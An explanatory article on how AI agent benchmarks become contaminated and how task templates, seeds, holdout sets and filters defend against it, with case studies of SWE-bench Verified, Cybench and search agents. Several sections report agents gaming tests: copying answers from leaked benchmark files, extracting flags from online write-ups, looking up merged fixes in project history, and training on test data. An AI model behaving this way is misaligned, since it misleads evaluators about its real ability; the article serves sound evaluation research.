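# Contamination of AI agent benchmarks, and the defences of task templates, seeds and sealed test sets

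## What contamination is and how agent benchmarks leak

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a phone. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, or a program that generates them, with a rule for scoring the results. The benchmark's grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent solved a task. Contamination occurs when the agent has seen the tasks or their answers before the test, or finds them during it. The agent's score then depends partly on memory or copying, so it is a poorer guide to how the agent will do on unfamiliar work.

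An agent benchmark has more parts that can leak than a written exam. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe the usual set-up, in which the agent receives a task description, an environment and a set of tools, and the grader checks the outcome, for instance by running tests on the agent's code. The description, the reference solution and the grader's hidden tests can each leak separately.

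Training-data contamination means that the model's training data contained the tasks, their solutions or close variants. Run-time contamination, which some authors call search-time or solution contamination, means that the agent finds the answer during the test, on the web or in its environment. For example, Zhu and colleagues note that in KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, the correct results stayed in the processor's memory, where agents could read them.

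*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the problem with a similar exam. Two students both score 92%, one by reasoning and one with prior access to the answer key, and nobody can tell them apart from the score alone. The two kinds of contamination need different remedies, because cleaning the training data doesn't stop an agent from looking up answers in a live browser, and an agent without a browser can still recall answers it memorised in training.

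### Routes by which tasks leak

Many benchmarks leak because they adapt tasks from material that was already public. *AgentGA* (2026) tests agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science site, and acknowledges that public forums and archived winning solutions for some of them predate the models' training cutoffs. Benchmarks that ask an agent to reproduce or rediscover a scientific result have the same weakness because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, the target papers are very likely in the training data. Coding benchmarks built from old software repairs, such as SWE-bench Verified, have it too. Keeping the questions private does not solve this problem. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark drawn from published case reports, all of which the model may have seen in training even though nobody has leaked a question.

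Benchmarks leak most directly through their own publication. Benchmark authors put task files, solutions and tests on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face so that others can run them. Web crawlers collect the files, and other people copy them into their own projects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that such files reach training data. It gave base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test set, in order. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, each with its reference solution. One copy included a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the problems.

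The same authors looked for leaked grading rules in agents, following an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A well-read musician might guess those ranges, so a comparison between model versions is better evidence than this single case. While solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi-K3 did so on 1. These counts are rough because an automatic judge produced them from one attempt per task.

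Answers also leak through papers and forum posts. Some papers print a sample task and its solution in an appendix, and some bloggers analyse questions that models get wrong. Entrants in "capture the flag" contests, security exercises in which the solver must recover a secret string, often publish their solutions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a finding by the research lab Transluce that Claude 3.5 solved broken capture the flag tasks by supplying answers from memory. Because a broken task cannot be solved legitimately, a correct answer to one is stronger evidence of contamination than a high score would be.

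Agent transcripts are a newer source of contamination. A transcript records the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the result it submitted, so the transcript of a successful run is a worked solution. Evaluators publish transcripts so that others can check the scores, and crawlers then collect them like any other page.

Testing a closed model sends even an unpublished benchmark to the model's provider, because the model runs on the provider's servers. When the test involves an agent, the provider's log may include the contents of the environment as well as the prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article of June 2026, reports that some evaluators withheld their private prompts from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the company required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The evaluators were guarding against the possibility that Anthropic would train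 on this data, though the article does not report that it did.

Finally, developers can train on tasks modelled on the benchmark without copying any of it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) set agents the job of training other language models. The most common contamination it found was agents downloading the benchmark's test data and training on it, but some agents generated new examples instead. Claude Opus 4.6 went through a model's failures on BFCL, a test of calling software tools, sample by sample, and generated training examples for those failure patterns. Kimi K2.5 read the files of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, to extract its themes and scoring criteria, and wrote training data to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reserves "benchmaxxing" for optimisation that never uses the test items. That distinction is hard to apply in cases like these, where the new examples came from a close reading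 of the test.

### Canary strings, passwords and filters

A canary string is a unique marker that authors put in benchmark files so that developers can search their training data for it and drop every document that contains it. The practice goes back to BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark of 2022. It works only if the developer runs the search and the copied text still contains the marker. A single task pasted into a forum post won't include the marker, and a paraphrase almost never does.

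According to the forum post *reasons to care about canary strings*, several leading models have reproduced the BIG-bench canary, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove that they trained on the benchmark, because a model can also learn the string from an article about canaries. The post also reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter on canaries and instead looks for benchmark text. The post's author considers this method weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches benchmark questions even when the canary is missing. The two methods catch different documents, and both writers would like developers to use both.

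Password protection works earlier, when crawlers collect the data. Benchmark developers publish the tasks in an encrypted archive with the password next to it, so people can open the archive, but a crawler that does not enter passwords collects only unreadable data. Jacovi and colleagues argued for this in their 2023 paper *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*. The protection lasts until someone unpacks the archive and puts the contents online.

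Text-matching filters work without the cooperation of whoever copied the benchmark. The developer splits each benchmark text into overlapping runs of n consecutive words or word fragments, called n-grams, and searches the training data for the same runs. *MiST* (2026), which trained models for cybersecurity, used runs of 13 and removed a training sample after a single match, ignoring differences in punctuation, spacing and capitals. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 described a looser rule for long texts, which dropped a document if more than 40% of its 20-token runs also occurred in a benchmark. Loosening the rule keeps harmless text that shares only a stock phrase with the test, but it also lets partial copies through.

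Neither rule catches a rewording, because changing one word in every dozen breaks every run of 13. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) reached the level of GPT-4 after training on rephrased test items that such filters miss. One response is to match by meaning. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a second stage that turns texts into numerical vectors and retrieves training passages whose vectors are close to that of a benchmark item. This finds some paraphrases, but someone still has to decide how close the vectors must be to count as a match.

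Removing exact copies of a passage from the training data is not enough to stop a model from completing it word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted passages that a model could complete verbatim, then retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of these passages had near duplicates that the filter had left in the data, while others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them.

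Anthropic used exact matching, n-gram matching and canary filtering, then inspected the data by hand, and still found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 derived the fraction 27903/32768 and then had to add its numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the question, which did not follow from its working. Anthropic advised users of public tests to attach canary strings to model responses too, which would help with published transcripts. Three months later, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, but said contamination may have inflated the figure.

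### What a leak does to a score

Suppose that an agent's true skill on a benchmark of 500 tasks is 60%, and that it remembers a fifth of the tasks, which are no easier or harder than the rest. It passes the 100 remembered tasks from memory and solves 60% of the other 400, which makes 240. The reported score is 340 out of 500:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, or 68%

If an agent remembers a share m of the tasks and has a true skill s, its score is m + (1 − m)s, and the inflation is m(1 − s). Remembering the same share adds 14 points for an agent with a skill of 30% but only 2 points for one with a skill of 90%, so a leak that reaches every model makes weak and strong ones look more alike. A leak that reaches only some models can change their order. The agent in the example would rank above an uncontaminated one with a skill of 65%. The score also depends heavily on which tasks the agent remembers.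 It stays at 60% if the agent could have solved all 100 anyway, and rises to 80% if it would have failed them all.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* corrects for leaks with an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked item wrong but still counts it in the total. In the example, this gives 48%, well below the true skill. Dividing by the share of items that did not leak (0.48 / 0.8) recovers the true 60%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from 91.2% to 17.2% under the correction, with 80.1% of the problems leaked. The same division puts its accuracy on the remaining problems at about 86%. The published numbers can't show whether memory added only about five points or whether many of the remaining problems were also in the training data, since the method counts only complete recitations.

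### Fresh tasks, and how new they have to be

Because no filter guarantees clean training data, some benchmark authors try to renew the tasks instead. A template is a task description with blanks, such as "Add a meeting called ___ to the calendar on ___", and code that sets up the environment and checks the result however the blanks are filled. The values that fill the blanks, here a title and a date, are parameters, and a task with its blanks filled is an instance. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in generating an instance, so the same seed and code version give the same instance. The forum post *is procedural generation really contamination resistant* points out that researchers can publish their seeds, then run the test again with fresh ones, and that a clear drop in the score suggests that instances from the old seeds have leaked.

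A different approach is to use a holdout set, which consists of tasks that the benchmark's creators do not publish and use to check scores on the public ones. If the keeper of a holdout set also tries to hide it from the developers of the models tested, it is a sealed set. In the example above, the agent would score 68% on the public tasks and about 60% on an equally hard holdout set. If the holdout set had only 100 tasks, however, chance alone would typically move the holdout score by about 5 points either way, so an 8-point gap would be suggestive but not conclusive evidence of contamination.

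Fresh tasks can be new to three degrees. If only the parameter values are new, such as the meeting's title and date, a memorised answer fails but a memorised procedure still works. A new template, such as finding and moving all clashing meetings, requires a new procedure in a familiar program. With a new application or domain, the program is unfamiliar too.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the holdout set should differ from the tasks its developers could see. The researchers sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the generality each seemed to aim for, and counted a holdout set as adequate even if the benchmark's creators had only announced it.

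| Intended generality | What the authors should hold out | Benchmarks with an adequate holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| One task, under fixed conditions | More samples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | Samples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

New parameter values are enough for the first row, and for the second if they fall outside the familiar range. The third row needs new templates, and the fourth needs new domains. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no holdout set and no stated plan for one.

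Their main case is WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written procedures for the benchmark's particular tasks into the agent. To open a user's profile, for instance, it added a fixed ending and the user's name to the web address. Although no model had memorised anything, Kapoor and colleagues consider this worse than contaminated training data, because developers can program knowledge of a small test directly into the agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100%. They add that the design made sense for STeP's purpose, which was to carry out known tasks. STeP could have handled a new user name. They argue that new websites would have lowered its score drastically, but they did not test this.

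*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test of this sort for current coding agents. It uses MaxxBench, in which Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and updated the solutions and tests to match. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops could come from overfitting to the original tasks or from changes that made the tasks harder, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

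New domains make that ambiguity worse. An agent that does well in a calendar and badly in accounting software may have memorised the calendar tasks, or it may know nothing about accounting. Few tests include new domains, and ICLR Blogposts' *Ready For General Agents?* argues that researchers still do not measure how well general-purpose agents adapt to varied settings they have not seen.

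## SWE-bench Verified and the evidence of memorised solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real repairs to open-source software. AI companies used it for about eighteen months as their standard measure of progress in coding. OpenAI, which produced it with the original SWE-bench team in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of faulty tests and contamination. There is strong evidence that models had seen the tasks, but it is much less certain how much this raised their scores.

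### From a repaired bug to a benchmark task

The repairs come from GitHub, where programmers keep their projects' code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature by opening an issue. A programmer responds with a pull request, which proposes changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including Django, a framework for building websites. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the pull request, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

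The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the original human fix, called the gold patch. It does not see the gold patch or the tests. To solve the task, it must edit the code so that the failing tests pass and the tests that already passed still do. The average gold patch changes 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000. Claude 2, the best model in the first version of the study, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

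Each task's issue, fix and tests were public before the benchmark existed. Jimenez and colleagues therefore compared tasks from before and after 2023, telling the models which files to edit. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. GPT-4, run on only a quarter of the tasks, solved 1.96% of the older ones and none of the newer ones. Most models did about as well on the newer tasks, which Jimenez and colleagues considered promising, but with scores this low the comparison could have missed a large effect.

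Many of the tasks were also unfair. In one, a user reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for such problems. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 (most severe) on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either question.

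The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of these, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. When it announced the set, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated on these tasks.

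### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), progress on the benchmark had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

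In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. One such task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so an otherwise correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error.

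In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour that the description did not mention. For example, a task from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, comes from a pull request that fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If o3 passed a flawed task because it had memorised what the tests required, that task would not have entered the audit.

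An agent that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already close to that. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and a guess that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1.

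GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. That is still contamination, because the release notes describe part of the solution. A programmer making the original fix could not have read them, and an agent fixing new software will not have anything similar.

### How flawed tests reward memory

Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. An agent that remembers the pylint pull request can pass by naming its function `get_annotation`, while a correct repair that uses another name fails. In the SymPy task, an agent that remembers the original fix can repair all three faults, including the two that the description leaves out. OpenAI reports evidence that such knowledge made models more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but gives no figure for the effect.

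Memorisation raises an agent's score most on tasks it would otherwise fail. The extreme case is a task whose tests reject almost every solution written without memorisation.

Suppose that two equally skilled agents each solve 85% of the 418 tasks that the audit did not find flawed, or about 355. Neither can pass any of the 82 flawed tasks by skill alone, but one has memorised what the tests require in 41 of them. It scores 79% and the other scores 71%. If it had instead memorised solutions to 41 of the 418 tasks, its advantage would have been about one point, because it would have solved most of those tasks anyway.

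The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score, but memorisation may not explain every solution. An agent can sometimes guess a hidden name from the conventions of the surrounding code, and OpenAI published GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of the 31.

### What the models could recite

To look for memorised material more directly, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details, and it could change its instructions or write the first words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the information itself.

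All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI published one transcript for each model, and some of the transcripts are more convincing than others.

Gemini's response is the clearest example of memorisation. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. Gemini described the bug and reproduced both corrected regular expressions, with the right file and line numbers.

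GPT-5.2 received most of the title of a task about a needless database query when a login attempt has no user name. It produced the two lines that the human fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the title does not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for a user name under another field, such as an email address. Its version would turn away users who log in that way, which shows that a model can remember the text of a fix and still get the repair wrong.

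Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. OpenAI presents this as recall of the pull request's change. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so every copy of Astropy from shortly before the fix contains them, including the copy an agent receives with the task. The transcript shows that Claude had memorised some of Astropy's code, but it is weak evidence that Claude had seen the fix.

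OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder notes that a contaminated benchmark can make competitors' models look better, especially open ones, so a developer may gain by discrediting it. OpenAI's finding is more credible because it also reported memorisation by its own model, on a benchmark it had helped to create. But all three models it tested were closed, so the tests give no evidence about open ones. OpenAI also did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce from memory.

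### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), a study from Purdue University and Microsoft, had found signs of memorisation the year before. The researchers gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, without any of the code, and asked them to name a file that the human fix had changed. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% accuracy.

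A correct answer does not prove that a model had seen the task, because issues often contain clues. A bug report may include a file path, or a line of code that imports the faulty module. A model that knows how Django organises its files can also make a good guess. The researchers therefore ran the same test on three other groups of issues and compared the results. They also reported accuracy separately for issues without paths or import lines. Averaging the values in their charts over the ten models gives these figures:

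| Where the issues came from | Number of tasks | Accuracy on all issues | Accuracy without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Mostly newer issues in the same repositories | 217 | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 50% | 37% |

The researchers conclude that the models had memorised particular tasks and were also biased towards the 12 repositories in the benchmark. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because models did no better on newer issues from those repositories than on issues from other projects, such as NumPy and pandas. Most of the gap in performance is between the SWE-bench issues and the newer ones from the same repositories, as one would expect if the models had seen the old issues together with their fixes. The size of that gap is uncertain,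 because the paper gives a range of 50–68% for the newer issues in its text but 43–59% in its chart.

Differences in difficulty could also explain part of the gap. The developers who screened Verified removed tasks with vague descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. Newer issues may concern files that did not exist when a model was trained, or that the maintainers have since moved. The researchers compared issue length and the number of files for some of their benchmarks, but not for the newer issues or the seven other repositories.

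Liang and colleagues also gave eight of the models the code just before each changed passage and asked them to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12% to 32% of the tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest rate. Some changes are only a line long, and a good programmer might write the same line without having seen it. The team ran this test only on Verified, so they had no comparison to show how often such matches happen by chance.

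### How many points memory is worth

If a model recites details that it could not have worked out from the prompt, it must have been exposed to them before. This does not show how much of its score depends on that exposure, because it might have solved the same tasks anyway. It may also fail to use what it remembers, since 15 turns of questioning can extract material that never comes up in ordinary work. A model can also benefit from details that no questioner managed to extract.

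OpenAI concludes that higher scores on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development, and increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Its audit shows that exposure could be raising scores. Measuring the effect would require training the same model twice, once with the benchmark's issues and fixes in the data and once without them, and comparing the scores. The second training set would also have to exclude near duplicates of the fixes, such as later versions of the repaired code. OpenAI's analysis does not include this comparison. Few organisations could afford it for a leading model, and outsiders do not have the training data.

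An easier approach is to disguise the tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, first confirmed that the models had prior knowledge of the benchmark. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and recorded what a model could add from memory. Every model tested showed signs of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might have done from general knowledge of the project.

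The researchers then reworded the issues, renamed the projects' own files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They checked that the software behaved as before and still had the bug. A seed controlled the changes, so each run could use a different version of the same repository.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in points |
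|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The last row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. For the other three models, the researchers also tested each change separately. Renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. The agents also did much more work on the disguised tasks. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

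Part of the drop might have nothing to do with memory of the benchmark. A programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if every familiar name had changed, and that knowledge is a legitimate skill. To test whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 issues posted after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but it is a small test of one model. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could mask.

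Memory may also still help an agent despite the disguise. The bug works in the same way, so an agent that recognises it could recall the idea behind the fix and apply it under the new names. The drops of 6 to 14 points therefore don't set an upper or a lower limit on how much memory contributed.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) examines the model's solutions and reports a score of 93.9% on Verified, which means the model failed about 31 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found flawed, the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have worked out the unstated requirements from the code or remembered them, or OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

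Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each submitted patch was memorised. The estimate took account of copied code and distinctive comments, but discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models it was comparing and recalculated all the scores. According to *Section 6*, a set of online notes on the system card, pass rates stayed stable and Mythos Preview remained ahead however strict the filter was.

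This makes it unlikely that copied patches explain the model's lead. It is less informative about the flawed tests, because such a filter has little to detect when an agent remembers a single hidden name like `edit_only` and writes the rest itself.

Anthropic gave less detail for its next release, Claude Opus 4.7. In a footnote, it acknowledged that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems and said that the improvement over Opus 4.6 held without them. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out that Anthropic did not identify those problems. The remaining gap between the two models also doesn't show how inflated both scores are.

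### Who still reports the scores

OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting Verified scores and use SWE-bench Pro instead, although it later estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were also broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complained in November that AI companies acknowledge memorisation in footnotes but "keep reporting" their headline coding benchmark scores "anyway". His examples come from releases in the spring. He wants every published score to come with audit results, the tests' hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot calculate that second score by excluding the 82 tasks it found flawed.

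Some developers have since stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which launched a coding model on 24 November, compares eight models on five benchmarks, none of which is Verified. Academic researchers still use Verified, as Chen and colleagues did in September, partly because its known leaks make it useful for studying memorisation.

Epoch AI also continues to publish Verified scores, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. It blocks network access and deletes the part of each repository's history that comes after the issue, because an agent could otherwise find the human fix while working on the task.

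## BrowseComp, Cybench and answers found during the test

An agent that searches the web during a test can find the benchmark online, even if the benchmark was published too late for the underlying model to have memorised it. Suppose a model's training data ends in May and researchers publish a new set of questions and answers in September. In October, an agent built on that model could search for the wording of a question, open a copy of the set and read the answer.

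The test environment can also contain the answer, as with the project histories that Epoch AI trims before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

### Search agents and published question sets

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened to three search agents made by Perplexity in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested the agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions; and GPQA, a graduate-level science test that they ran four times. They logged every page the agents retrieved and flagged an attempt if one of the pages was on Hugging Face and had the benchmark's name in its address.

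The agents retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of the SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of the GPQA attempts. In one HLE run, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in a copy of the benchmark and submitted the copied one. The creators of HLE and GPQA had restricted access to the official files on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies, and some had removed the canary string.

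On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro more than 10 points. The flagged questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak raised the overall HLE score by only about half a point (3.4% of the questions times 15 points). The researchers point out that small differences can still matter on a hard benchmark like HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by just 2.2 points.

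The true share of affected questions is probably higher, because the check missed copies on other sites. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, the agents scored lower on HLE and SimpleQA. Newer pages had therefore helped the agents, though some of those pages may have been ordinary reference material. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

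In a later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the contents of web pages as well as their addresses. They tested agents on six sets of medical questions and used an AI judge to look for the answers in what the agents retrieved. They counted separately the pages that were only on a site likely to host the benchmark, the pages that contained the question's text, and the pages that also gave the answer. Only pages with the answer reliably improved accuracy.

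The main agent tested, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, found the answers to about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, but to 24% in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams that many revision websites reproduce. The leak had a modest effect on the MedMCQA score. The agent was right on about 95% of the questions whose answers it had found and about 85% of the others, for an overall score of 87%. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It had little room to improve, since it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it.

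Wang and colleagues say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in HLE. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those for which the search returned no suspicious web address (20.8%). But the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent's search found the actual answer for only three of the 149, which can explain at most two percentage points of the gap.

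### CAISI's search through its old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, looked for the same problem in agents that write and run code. It built an AI tool to search its records of past tests, which Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from past capture the flag contests, and write-ups of the solutions to many of them are online. CAISI found that GPT-5 used these write-ups to solve three of the tasks and o3 used them to solve one. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for text in the format of the secret string and submitted what it found. The tool found no such cases among the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

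CAISI also ran five models once each on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with internet access so that agents could install software packages. On two tasks, o3 used the connection to read a later version of the code it was supposed to repair, and then passed. Claude Opus 4 opened some later changes in the projects' histories, but none was the fix for the task it was working on.

These cases make up 0.3% of the Cybench runs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified runs. People at CAISI checked the successful cases that the tool flagged, but the tool could have missed others, so both figures are minimums. The comparison between models on Cybench is also rough, because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes and run some models more often than others.

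An agent can find answers during a test without the internet. CAISI found that agents had taken the secret string for one Cybench task from a configuration file accidentally left within their reach.

### Coding agents that look up the fix

Jain found much higher rates in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding software company Cursor. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, without knowing which had passed. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts, usually by finding the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web. In 9% of all attempts, the agent had taken the fix from the project's history.

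Jain then removed the history and blocked the web, except for sites for installing packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Tasks where Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but it lost only 14 points, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

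Jain also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 repairs in several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | History and web open | History and web closed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.40 |
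| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points when both can use the history and the web, but by only 1.6 points when they can't. Most of the apparent progress between the two versions therefore depended on access to existing fixes or to other useful material on the web, such as documentation.

Cursor has a commercial reason to criticise public benchmarks, since it promotes its own private one. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more believable. The benchmark files Cursor used predated a correction by SWE-bench's maintainers that removes later history. Jain adds that the rate depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

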